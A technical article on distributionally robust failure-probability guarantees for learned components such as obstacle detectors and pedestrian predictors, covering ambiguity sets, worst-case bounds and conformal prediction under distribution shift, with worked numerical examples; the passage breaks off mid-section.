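# Distributionally robust probabilistic guarantees for learned components under distribution shift

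## What does a probabilistic guarantee for a learned component promise, and when does it lapse?

A learned component is one part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Examples include neural networks that find obstacles in a car's camera images or predict where a pedestrian will walk next. Nobody can read an obstacle detector's weights and prove that it will find every obstacle, so engineers test it on many cases and state, with some confidence, that it fails in at most a small fraction of cases. That statement holds for the nominal distribution, the probability distribution that produced the test data. The deployment distribution, which is the distribution of inputs in use, can differ from the nominal one because of weather, a new city or a scratched lens. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift.

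Distributionally robust methods make the guarantee hold for every distribution in a set around the nominal one. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should buy if he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

### A contract for an obstacle detector

Take a car with a forward camera. A neural detector turns each image into boxes around obstacles, a planner picks a path that stays clear of the boxes, and a controller steers and brakes along that path. To reason about the whole chain, engineers borrow the assume-guarantee contract from software verification. *ScenicProver* (2025), which presents a verification framework of that name, defines a contract as a pair of an assumption A and a guarantee G, and a run of the system satisfies the contract when A implies G. For the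 detector, A might be "daylight, dry road, an obstacle taller than 30 cm within 50 m", and G might be "within half a second the detector returns a box that encloses the obstacle". No detector manages this every time, so a probabilistic contract adds a failure probability p, say 0.1% per encounter:

$$\Pr(A \Rightarrow G) \ge 1 - p.$$

The guarantee is useful because it also limits the chance of a collision. If the planner stays out of every box and the controller follows the path, a collision requires a missed obstacle, so the chance of a collision is at most p per encounter. Over a thousand independent encounters at 0.1%, though, the chance of at least one miss is about 63%. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes one way to get such contracts for perception modules, which come with no specification of their own. The method is to build from data a description that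 is deliberately wider than the module's real behaviour, then verify the closed loop against it. Earlier work did this for lane keeping and automated landing, and proved, for instance, that a car stays between its lane boundaries. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats a case close to the example here, automatic braking with the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA.

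Because the contract is an implication, a run in which A is false satisfies it automatically. A drive at night therefore doesn't break the detector's contract, but the contract guarantees nothing about that drive. Night drives left in the test data would count as successes and inflate the score, so a fair test counts only the encounters in which A holds.

A second assumption, usually unwritten, is that encounters in use follow the nominal distribution, under which the engineers measured the probability in the formula. If they don't, the guarantee can lapse even though A still holds. For example, the car may drive on dry roads in daylight, as A requires, but in a northern winter, when the sun is low in the lens far more often than it was in testing.

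### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the detector passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability were p, such a clean record would have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

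3,000 trials without a failure support the contract at p = 0.1%, and a claim of one failure in a million requires three million such trials. A single failure among the n trials raises the upper bound on the failure probability to about 4.7/n.

The guarantee depends heavily on the trials being independent. Three thousand consecutive video frames may show the same parked van in the same light, in which case they are much closer to one trial than to 3,000.

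Write $\hat p$ for the failure rate in the tests, $p_{\text{nom}}$ for the true failure probability under the nominal distribution and $p_{\text{dep}}$ for the one under the deployment distribution. The error that matters splits in two:

$$p_{\text{dep}} - \hat p = (p_{\text{nom}} - \hat p) + (p_{\text{dep}} - p_{\text{nom}}).$$

The term $p_{\text{nom}} - \hat p$ is sampling error, which comes from having finite data from the right distribution. The 3/n bound controls it, and ten times as many failure-free trials make the bound ten times smaller. The term $p_{\text{dep}} - p_{\text{nom}}$ is the effect of shift, and it does not depend on n. Thirty thousand failure-free daytime trials would lower the bound on the daytime failure rate to 0.01% but would not change the failure rate at night. A larger test can even do harm, because it tightens the bound in the safety report while that bound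 still covers only the daytime failure rate, which is the wrong rate for the road.

### How much accuracy goes missing

The shift term can be large even when people carefully try to reproduce the original distribution. The classic evidence comes from image classification. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard benchmarks, by following the original procedures for collecting images. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that published accuracies fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet, and that error rates rose by 50 to 100%. Sampling error on test sets of thousands of images is a point or two, so it can't account for most of this change.

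Cauchois and colleagues also point out why developers rarely notice a shift. Developers usually shuffle one pool of data and split it at random into training, validation and test sets. This gives all three sets the same distribution, so the test can't reveal a shift that occurs in deployment.

In a small project, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) directly measured a guarantee lapsing between clear days and night. They took a fixed detector, YOLOv8x, and chose its confidence threshold (the score above which a box counts as a detection) on clear-day images, using a statistical procedure meant to keep the share of missed objects at or below 20%. On night images from the same driving dataset, BDD100K, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at that threshold. Choosing separate thresholds on night data brought the miss rate back within the 20% limit, but produced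 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A planner could not drive with that many false obstacles, so the repaired guarantee is close to useless in practice even though it holds.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, report a larger effect. They trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset, ACDC. Performance fell by up to 62.90%, with the worst result at night. They attribute the loss solely to the change of environment, which seems too strong because the dataset changed too, and some of the drop may come from different roads, cameras or labelling habits. The night subset also holds only 57 buses and 22 trucks against 2,000 cars, so any average that weights the classes equally is unreliable. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though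 its direction is hardly in doubt.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x denote the input, here the camera image, and y the correct answer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution of x and y changes.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. One example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Such a shift can invalidate a guarantee even if the model's output for any given image stays the same. Suppose an obstacle detector misses 0.05% of obstacles by day and 2% by night. If 1% of test encounters happen at night, the failure rate is about 0.07%, well within the contract. If 40% of encounters in service happen at night, the rate is 0.83%, about twelve times as high.

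In a label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Near a school, children make up a larger share of the obstacles than in the test data, but they look the same. If the detector misses children more often than cars, its overall failure rate goes up.

A concept shift changes p(y|x) but leaves p(x) unchanged. For example, the operator might decide that cardboard boxes on the road, which the labellers had marked as harmless, now count as obstacles. The images are the same as before, but some of the old test labels are now wrong, so rerunning the old tests would not reveal the shift.

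Real shifts seldom fit just one of these categories. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where vehicle types, weather and road layout all differ. Cauchois and colleagues, following the statistician Michael Jordan, argue that a pure covariate shift is in practice no more plausible than a general one, especially when unrecorded causes influence both x and y. This is a large part of the argument for guarantees that assume a limit on how far the distribution moves but not on how it moves.

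### A shift that the system causes itself

The shifts described so far come from outside the system, but a detector inside a control loop can also cause one, because its outputs determine where the vehicle goes and therefore which images it receives next. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calls this closed-loop distribution shift. Suppose an engineer drives a robot around with its current detector, records the errors, and corrects the detector so that it meets its guarantee on the recorded views. The corrected detector reports larger obstacles, so the planner takes wider turns. The robot then sees the furniture from angles that are missing from the recording, so the recorded data no longer justify the correction.

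Dixit and colleagues made the guarantee independent of the robot's route. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, had to cross a room among chairs using 3DETR, an off-the-shelf detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around objects. They simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs each and ran the detector in each room from the 2,000 fixed positions that the motion planner uses to build its paths. Each room's score was the smallest margin that, when added to all the predicted boxes, would enclose every visible chair from every position. They then used conformal prediction, a method of calibrating on held-out scores, which takes a high quantile of the 400 scores as a margin that suffices in a new room with a chosen probability. Because this margin covers the worst position in the room, the guarantee holds whichever positions the planner visits. The guarantee is about new rooms, so the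 800,000 views count as 400 trials.

For a guaranteed safety rate of 85%, the margin was 0.73 m on each side of each box. A baseline that averaged errors over positions, and so ignored closed-loop shift, gave a margin of 0.02 m. To prevent the larger margin from filling the room, the robot treats space as occupied only if all its successive views mark it as occupied. The space wrongly included in the boxes therefore shrinks as the robot walks.

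In 100 new simulated rooms, the method produced no collisions, while the baseline collided in 14% and at some point mistook part of a chair for free space in 54%. Making the planner weigh the remaining distance to the goal ten times more heavily then led the robot to visit different positions. The baseline's misdetections rose from 54% to 64%, and the new method's rose from 0% to 2%. The baseline's collisions, however, fell from 14% to 2%. The experiment thus supports the claim that closed-loop shift damages perception, but not the further claim that it raises collisions.

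In hardware trials with 30 arrangements of real chairs, the method was safe in 90% of trials and the baseline hit a chair in half. That is encouraging, but 27 safe trials out of 30 would be unsurprising even if the true failure rate were 24%, so these trials alone can't confirm the 85% safety rate. The real rooms also held four to eight chairs, while the calibration rooms held one to five. The proof requires both to come from the same distribution, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover the hardware test. It doesn't cover moving obstacles either. The method removes only the distribution shift that the robot itself causes, not shift from other changes in the environment.

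### Guarantees over a set of distributions

To handle that remaining shift one needs a way to say how far apart two distributions are. Let P be the nominal distribution and D some measure of difference. An ambiguity set is the set of distributions over which the guarantee must hold, usually a ball around P:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \{\, Q : D(Q, P) \le r \,\}.$$

The radius $r$ of the ball is measured in the units of $D$. It is large enough if the ball contains the actual deployment distribution $Q_{\text{dep}}$, that is, if $D(Q_{\text{dep}}, P) \le r$.

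Kuhn and colleagues review the common choices of D. The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a heap of mass and asks for the least average distance over which one must move the mass to turn P into Q:

$$W_1(Q, P) = \inf_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,\hat z) \sim \gamma}\,[\, d(z, \hat z)\,].$$

Here d is a distance between two inputs, and γ is a transport plan, a joint distribution of z and ẑ with marginals Q and P that specifies how much mass moves from each ẑ to each z. If every image in service is a darkened copy of a test image, at distance d = 0.1 from the original, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.1.

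An f-divergence looks only at the likelihood ratio, how much more or less probable Q makes each outcome than P does:

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[ f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],$$

with f convex and f(1) = 0. Taking f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives chi-squared. Total variation also belongs to this family and has a simpler description, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event B:

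$$\mathrm{TV}(Q, P) = \sup_{B} \, |Q(B) - P(B)|.$$

The choice of distance matters a good deal for the detector. If the test data contain no night images, a distribution of night images is infinitely far from P in Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared terms, so no ball of finite radius contains it. Its total variation from P is 1, the maximum, and a ball of that radius contains every distribution. The Wasserstein distance stays finite and depends on how different the images are under d. When the shift is only a new mix of familiar conditions, such as more rain and less sun, the likelihood ratio describes it naturally, whereas the Wasserstein distance depends on how far sunny images must move under d to become rainy ones.

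Two more terms connect these balls to control. A chance constraint is a requirement that a condition hold with at least a given probability. For a decision u, such as a planned path, and an uncertain outcome Z, such as the position of a pedestrian, it reads

$$\Pr\,(g(u, Z) \le 0) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where g is positive when the car comes too close. The Lipschitz constant of a function h is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs:

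$$L = \sup_{z \ne z'} \frac{|h(z) - h(z')|}{d(z, z')}.$$

When L is small, a small movement of probability mass can't change the average of h by much, so a Wasserstein radius gives a bound on loss.

The detector's contract can now take its robust form:

$$\Pr_{Q}(A \Rightarrow G) \ge 1 - p \quad \text{for every } Q \in \mathcal{Q}.$$

Requiring the guarantee to hold "for every" distribution in the set replaces the assumption that deployment matches testing exactly, which is almost always false, with the assumption that deployment lies within r of testing, which may be true. The stated p must hold under the most harmful distribution in the set, even one that no engineer would have thought of. It is not an average over plausible conditions, because nobody assigns probabilities to the distributions in the set. Setting r = 0 gives the ordinary contract. If r is too large, the set includes distributions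 made up almost entirely of the detector's failures, and no useful p can be guaranteed.

Trials under P cannot show how large the radius r of a robust contract must be to cover shift. Much of the literature that Kuhn and colleagues survey centres the ball on the observed data and lets r shrink to zero as data accumulate. Such a ball protects against sampling error, but a ball meant to cover shift has to keep its size however large n becomes. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, quantify sampling error and shift separately. From test runs they build a set of models that contains the true system with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the data. They prove that under every model in the set the chance of an unsafe run is at most β. Then they collect runs in the new environment and compute a probability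 1 − γ that the system there still falls inside the set. More test runs improve α, but only data from the new environment bear on γ, which also depends on the prior used in the calculation.

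## How large can a failure probability become when the distribution shifts by a bounded amount?

A robust contract needs one number from its ambiguity set, the highest failure probability under any distribution in the set. From here on, A stands for the failure event, in which the contract's assumption holds but its guarantee fails, and p = P(A) is its probability under the nominal distribution P. The number wanted is

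$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} Q(A).$$

The set contains infinitely many distributions, but for the common balls, a formula or a search over a single number gives the largest failure probability. This is the probability an adversary could achieve by choosing the worst Q in the ball. Below, ρ is the radius for distances that compare probabilities, and ε is the radius for distances that measure how far probability mass moves.

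The set of possible distributions doesn't have to be a ball. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) surveys various ways to model an uncertain distribution, and Scarf's newsvendor model used a set that fixes only the mean and variance of demand. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) object in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that the worst-case demand in Scarf's set takes only two values, and that an order planned against it does badly in likelier situations. A ball at least restricts the worst case to distributions near one that there is reason to believe in.

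### Total variation: adding the radius

Total variation limits the change in the probability of every event, including A, so

$$Q(A) \le p + \rho.$$

The worst-case shift moves probability ρ from successful encounters to failures, raising the failure probability from p to p + ρ. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.01, the worst case is 2%.

Kuhn and colleagues relate the total variation ball to Peter Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction ρ of the data comes from an arbitrary other source. If one encounter in a hundred came from a source on which the detector always fails, the failure rate would rise from 1% to 0.99 × 1% + 1% = 1.99%. The adversary in the total variation ball can raise it to 2% by replacing only successes, whereas contamination also replaces a few encounters that would have failed anyway.

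### f-divergences: a problem with two outcomes

An f-divergence depends on the likelihood ratio L = dQ/dP at every possible input, which for camera images means a function on millions of dimensions. For the probability of one event, almost all of this detail drops out. Let q = Q(A). Under P, the average of L over the failures is q/p, and its average over the successes is (1 − q)/(1 − p). Because f is convex, Jensen's inequality says that the average of f(L) over a group is at least f of the average of L. Applying it to the failures and to the successes gives

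$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) \;\ge\; p\, f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right) + (1-p)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the divergence between flips of two coins that land on "failure" with probabilities q and p. The bound holds because discarding information (here, everything about an encounter except whether it failed) can't increase a divergence, which is the data-processing inequality. Equality holds when L is constant over failures and constant over successes. The adversary therefore does best by making every failure more common by one factor and every success rarer by another. The worst case is the largest q for which the right-hand side is at most ρ. Cauchois and colleagues use this reduction to find worst-case quantiles, and solve the remaining problem by binary search.

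For chi-squared with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the right-hand side simplifies to

$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{2p(1-p)} \le \rho \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = p + \sqrt{2\rho\, p(1-p)}.$$

At p = 1% and ρ = 0.01, this gives about 2.4%. Failures become 2.4 times as common, and every success becomes about 1.4% rarer. A representation of chi-squared that Kuhn and colleagues prove gives another way to read the formula. If an encounter scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't, the average score can rise by at most √(2ρ) times the score's standard deviation under P. Here that limit is 0.14 × 0.0995, or 1.4 percentage points.

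The factor of ½ is a convention, and it is easy to miss. Kuhn and colleagues define chi-squared without it, and under their definition a radius of 0.01 gives a worst-case failure probability of only 2.0%. Cauchois and colleagues state the matching result for a success probability β, which is β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)). They define the divergence there with f(t) = (t − 1)², but the formula is correct for f(t) = ½(t − 1)².

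For Kullback-Leibler the condition is

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le \rho,$$

which has no closed-form solution for q. Trying values is quick, though. At p = 1%, the left-hand side is 0.00996 for q = 2.70% and 0.01007 for q = 2.71%, so a radius of 0.01 allows about 2.7%.

The differences between the three balls look small at p = 1%, but they become large when failures are rare. With ρ = 0.01 throughout, the worst cases are:

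| Nominal failure probability | Total variation | Chi-squared (with the ½) | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.55% | 0.82% |
| One in a million | 1.0% | 0.014% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |

In a total variation ball, the adversary can introduce failures that never occur under the original distribution, so the worst-case failure probability is at least ρ, however good the component is. In chi-squared and Kullback-Leibler balls, the adversary can only make existing failures more likely. A one-in-a-million failure can still become about 140 times as likely under chi-squared and nearly 1,600 times as likely under Kullback-Leibler.

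Engineers don't know p exactly, but they can use the upper confidence bound from their tests in its place, because all three worst cases rise with p at the small values that matter here. After 3,000 trials without a failure, that bound is 0.1%, so the second row of the table applies.

### Wasserstein: moving the nearest mass first

Under the Wasserstein distance, the shift needed to turn an encounter into a failure depends on how close the encounter already was to failing. Suppose X is a pedestrian's position at the moment the car passes, A is the strip of road the car sweeps, and d(X, A) is the gap between them in metres. A radius of ε = 0.02 m lets the adversary move pedestrians by at most 2 cm on average over all encounters. The adversary could move everyone by 2 cm, or move one pedestrian in a hundred by 2 m and leave the rest where they are.

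Moving an amount of probability p across a gap of d metres uses p × d of the budget. The outcomes closest to failure therefore use the least budget per unit of probability, so the adversary should move them first and continue in order of increasing distance until the budget runs out. Gao and Kleywegt prove that this greedy procedure is optimal.

For example, suppose 100 recorded encounters have equal weight, none is a collision, and the three smallest gaps are 0.6 m, 1.2 m and 1.5 m. Moving the first pedestrian into the strip uses 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 m of the 0.02 m budget. Moving the second uses 0.012 m, which leaves 0.002 m. Moving the third would take 0.015 m, so the adversary can move only 13% of that pedestrian's probability. The worst-case collision probability is therefore 1% + 1% + 0.13% = 2.13%.

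Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, give the general answer as a dual problem, a minimisation whose value equals the adversary's maximum:

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon} Q(A) \;=\; \inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_P\big[(1-\lambda\, d(X,A))_+\big]\Big\},$$

where (·)₊ replaces negative values by zero. One can think of λ as a price for movement, in units of probability per metre. At this price, moving an encounter into A gains 1 and costs λd(X, A), so it pays only if the gap is shorter than 1/λ. The expectation adds up the profits, and λε is the value of the budget.

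It takes two lines to show that the right-hand side is never too small. Let a transport plan move x to y. Then

$$\mathbf{1}\{y \in A\} \;\le\; \lambda\, d(x,y) + (1-\lambda\, d(x,A))_+ ,$$

because the left-hand side is zero unless y lies in A, and if it does, d(x, y) is at least d(x, A), so the right-hand side is at least 1. Averaging over the plan gives Q(A) ≤ λε + E[(1 − λd(X, A))₊] for every λ. The greedy plan shows that the best λ attains equality. In the example the best price is λ = 1/1.5, set by the gap of the pedestrian whom the adversary could only partly afford. The dual is then 0.0133 + 0.01 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.0213, the same 2.13% as before.

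The dual is useful in practice because it involves only the nominal distribution, which engineers can sample, and a search over one number. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends it to several transport budgets, with one multiplier for each, so one budget could limit how far positions move and another how much speeds change. The dual also holds when a training loss replaces the event, which links it to adversarial training.

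Blanchet and Murthy also show that if the nominal distribution puts no probability exactly at distance 1/λ from A, the worst-case failure probability equals the nominal probability of coming within 1/λ of A. The worst shift therefore has the same effect on this probability as a wider car. Suppose the gaps are spread evenly near the strip, with 1% of pedestrians within 1 m and 2% within 2 m. Moving everyone within 2 m into the strip shifts 2% of pedestrians by an average of 1 m, which uses a budget of 0.02 m, so the worst case under that budget is 2%. A budget a hundred times smaller, a fifth of a millimetre, still allows 0.2%. The worst case here grows with the square root of the budget because the pedestrians closest to the strip need to move the least.

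### A bound that needs less information

The dual requires the whole distribution of gaps near A. A rougher bound needs only the probability of coming within one chosen distance t:

$$Q(A) \;\le\; P\big(d(X,A)\le t\big) + \frac{\varepsilon}{t}.$$

To prove it, let a transport plan of average length at most ε move X to Y. If Y lies in A, then either X started within t of A or the plan moved it by more than t. The first case has probability P(d(X, A) ≤ t), and the second has probability at most ε/t by Markov's inequality. If X has a 1% chance of being within 1 m of A, then for a radius of ε = 0.02 m, the probability that Y lies in A is at most 1% + 0.02/1 = 3%.

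In the example with 100 encounters, the true worst case was 2.13%, so the simpler bound is too high by just under one percentage point. Choosing t just below 1.2 m instead of 1 m would lower the bound to about 2.7%.

The earlier formulas for total variation and f-divergences need only a count of failures, but all the Wasserstein results also require engineers to record near misses and how close each came to failure. Engineers can measure this closeness for a pedestrian's position. It is much harder to measure for a neural network that reads images, because the distance from a given image to the nearest one the network would misread is hard to compute.

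### Higher orders, and the Lévy-Prokhorov ball

The distance W₁ charges in proportion to the length of a move. The Wasserstein distance of order k makes long moves more expensive by averaging the k-th power of the length:

$$W_k(Q,P) = \Big(\inf_\gamma \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[d(z,\hat z)^k\big]\Big)^{1/k}.$$

For the Wasserstein distance of order k, the dual keeps its form, with dᵏ in place of d and εᵏ in place of ε. The simple bound becomes P(d(X, A) ≤ t) + (ε/t)ᵏ. For order 2, with ε = 0.02 m and t = 1 m as before, it gives 1.04% instead of 3%. The guarantee is tighter because the order-2 ball is smaller than the order-1 ball of the same radius. For example, moving one pedestrian in a hundred by 2 m is a shift of 0.02 m in W₁ but 0.2 m in W₂, so the order-2 ball of radius 0.02 m excludes it.

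As k grows without limit, what counts is the longest move rather than the average. In a ball of order infinity, every bit of probability may move by up to ε and none may move farther. The worst case is simply

$$\sup_{W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon} Q(A) = P\big(d(X,A)\le\varepsilon\big),$$

the nominal chance of coming within ε of failure. This suits a sensor whose error has a hard limit, but a single pedestrian who does something new would break the assumption.

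The Lévy-Prokhorov ball allows for such exceptions. It contains every Q for which some transport plan moves at most a fraction ρ of the mass farther than ε. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove that this ball is the result of two simpler balls applied in turn:

$$\mathcal{B}_{\varepsilon,\rho}(P) = \bigcup_{\tilde P:\, W_\infty(P,\tilde P)\le\varepsilon} \big\{Q : \mathrm{TV}(\tilde P, Q)\le\rho\big\}.$$

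To see why, take a plan for some Q in the ball and carry out only the moves of length ε or less. This gives an intermediate distribution P̃ within ε of P in the order-infinity distance. The remaining moves involve at most a fraction ρ of the mass, so they change P̃ by at most ρ in total variation. Conversely, if all the mass first moves by at most ε and a fraction ρ then jumps anywhere, at most a fraction ρ ends up farther than ε from where it started. The ball reduces to the total variation ball when ε = 0 and to the order-infinity ball when ρ = 0.

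The worst case follows the same two steps. The adversary first pulls every encounter within ε of failure into A, then turns a further fraction ρ of the encounters into failures:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{B}_{\varepsilon,\rho}(P)} Q(A) = P\big(d(X,A)\le\varepsilon\big)+\rho,$$

as long as the sum is at most 1. Aolaritei and colleagues derive the matching result for a prediction that counts as correct when an error score stays below a threshold s. If F(s) is the nominal probability of a score up to s, the worst-case success probability is F(s − ε) − ρ.

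The simple Wasserstein bound follows from the Lévy-Prokhorov bound. By Markov's inequality, every distribution in the W₁ ball of radius 0.02 m can be reached by moving at most 2% of the original distribution's mass farther than 1 m, so the ball lies inside the Lévy-Prokhorov ball with a distance of 1 m and a fraction of 2%. The worst-case failure probability in that larger ball is 1% + 2%, the same 3% as before.

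### A radius of 0.01 means different things

The table above uses ρ = 0.01 in every column, but the balls have unrelated sizes because each radius measures a different quantity. A total variation radius is an amount of probability, a Kullback-Leibler radius is an average log-likelihood ratio, and a chi-squared radius is half the average squared change in relative likelihood. A Wasserstein radius is a length, so its numerical value becomes a hundred times larger when the units change from metres to centimetres. The table therefore doesn't show that Kullback-Leibler is the most cautious choice at p = 1% or that total variation is the least cautious.

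A fairer comparison measures the same shift in all the distances. In the earlier example of covariate shift, night encounters rise from 1% to 40% and the detector's nominal failure rate is about 0.07%. The shift is 0.39 in total variation, 1.18 in Kullback-Leibler and 7.7 in chi-squared. If each ball has the smallest radius that contains this shift, the worst-case failure probability is about 39% for total variation, 24% for Kullback-Leibler and 10% for chi-squared. Total variation, which gave the lowest figure at equal radii and p = 1%, now gives the highest. All three guarantees are far too pessimistic here, since the detector's actual failure rate after the shift is 0.83%. They allow for any shift within the ball, including one that turns successes into failures, whereas the real shift only made night encounters more common.

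### What each ball leaves out

Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared balls exclude every distribution that gives positive probability to events that P never produces, such as night images after a purely daytime test. Kuhn and colleagues trace this to how fast f grows. For both divergences, f(t)/t goes to infinity with t, so giving such an event even a tiny probability makes the divergence infinite. This restriction is severe when the ball surrounds a finite set of recorded images, because the ball then contains only reweighted versions of those images, and the deployment distribution is almost never one of them.

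The restriction also affects models that look nearly identical. Blanchet and Murthy note that two distributions can produce the same samples with high probability and still have infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the nominal model describes a pedestrian's path as a diffusion, a continuous random walk with a given volatility, then a Kullback-Leibler ball of any finite radius contains only diffusions with exactly that volatility, so it excludes models in which pedestrians move slightly more erratically.

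Some other f-divergences, such as total variation and Kullback-Leibler with its two arguments swapped, allow events that P never produces. Under the swapped Kullback-Leibler divergence with a radius of 0.01, such an event can have a probability of up to 1 − e^(−0.01), about 1%. As Gao and Kleywegt note, this limit doesn't depend on how extreme the event is, so it is the same for a pedestrian half a step from a recorded position and a pedestrian falling from a bridge.

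Likelihood ratios do not depend on how close outcomes are to each other, and Gao and Kleywegt use images to show why this can be a problem. A poor camera has flattened the contrast of a scene, and an engineer wants a ball around the observed histogram of grey levels that is large enough to contain the true one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the observed histogram is 5.05 for the true image but only 2.33 for an image so dark that hardly any detail is visible, so any ball that contains the true histogram also contains the dark one. In Wasserstein distance, the true image is closer, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one. Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the frequency of each grey level separately, so it does not reflect that level 100 is almost the same shade as level 101.

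Total variation has this weakness in an extreme form. If every recorded pedestrian had stood a millimetre to the left, hardly any position would match a recorded one, so the total variation distance from the record would be close to 1. Gao and Kleywegt observe that total variation is itself a Wasserstein distance, under a metric that puts any two different points at distance 1, whether they are a millimetre or a kilometre apart.

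Wasserstein balls avoid these problems by using a metric, but somebody has to choose it, and the obvious choices for images are poor. One such choice is to add up the changes in grey level across all pixels. In a greyscale image of a million pixels, brightening every pixel by one level, which nobody would notice, moves the image by 1,000,000. Painting over a distant pedestrian who fills 500 pixels, with an average change of 100 levels, moves it by only 50,000. A ball large enough to allow the faint brightening is therefore also large enough to allow pedestrians to be erased. The formula for the worst case is still correct, but the result can reflect erased pedestrians rather than the lighting change the ball was meant to cover.

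Distributions in a Wasserstein ball can also place very little probability far from anything the nominal distribution P produces. In a W₁ ball of radius 0.02 m, at most 0.02/20 = 0.1% of the probability can lie 20 m or more away. For the same radius, the limit is one in a million for order 2 and zero for order infinity. If pedestrians in a new city often step out far from where anyone stood in the test data, the ball includes only distributions in which this behaviour is very rare.

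The Lévy-Prokhorov ball allows a fraction ρ of the probability mass to move any distance and the rest to move by at most ε. However, it gives a loose bound when only the mix of familiar conditions changes. If night driving rises from 1% to 40%, the ball needs ρ = 0.39 to include the new distribution, unless ε is large enough to turn a day image into a night image. The adversary can then turn that entire 39% into failures.

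## Can prediction sets keep their coverage after a shift?

Many learned components predict a value instead of raising an alarm, and their guarantees usually take the form of prediction sets. For example, a pedestrian predictor can output a disc that contains the pedestrian's position two seconds from now with probability 95%. Statisticians call this probability the set's coverage. If we count a position outside the disc as a failure, we can use the worst-case formulas for failure probabilities to calculate how much a shift can reduce coverage. We can then enlarge the disc until the worst-case coverage is acceptable.

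### Split conformal prediction

The standard way to build such sets is split conformal prediction. Engineers train the predictor and set aside n further cases that it has never seen, the calibration data. For each of these they compute a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly the prediction missed the true outcome. Here the score is the distance in metres between the predicted and the actual position. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as a threshold, where

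$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and 1 − α is the desired coverage. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 95%, k is 951. If the 951st score is 0.8 m, the prediction set for a new pedestrian contains every position whose score would be at most 0.8 m, which is a disc of that radius around the prediction. For a classifier, a common score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class, and the set then lists every class that the model finds probable enough.

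The proof assumes only that the 1,000 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,001, so it is among the 951 smallest with probability 951/1001, just over 95%. This holds for any distribution and even for a poor predictor, although a poor predictor produces large discs.

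The coverage argument assumes that the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, and a shift breaks this assumption. If pedestrians in a new city change direction more often, the new score tends to rank high and is less likely to fall below the threshold. More night driving has the same effect if the predictor's errors are larger at night.

### Coverage under tilted data

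Cauchois and colleagues tested how easily this happens on nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection. Fifty times per dataset, they split the data at random into thirds, trained a random forest on the first, calibrated 95% intervals on the second and measured coverage on the third. They then tilted the third part by giving each case x a weight proportional to

$$w(x) = \exp\!\big(a\, v^{\top}(x - \bar x)\big),$$

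where v is the direction in which the inputs vary most, x̄ is their mean and a sets the strength of the tilt. This is a pure covariate shift, and an unsurprising one, because the inputs already vary along v. Even with small tilts the intervals frequently covered less than 95% of the outcomes, and sometimes far less.

### A higher quantile

Their repair keeps the model and the score but takes a higher quantile of the calibration scores. Suppose a threshold covers a fraction β of outcomes under the nominal distribution. The lowest coverage in a chi-squared ball of radius ρ (with the factor of ½) is then the worst-case success probability from before,

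$$g_\rho(\beta) = \beta - \sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

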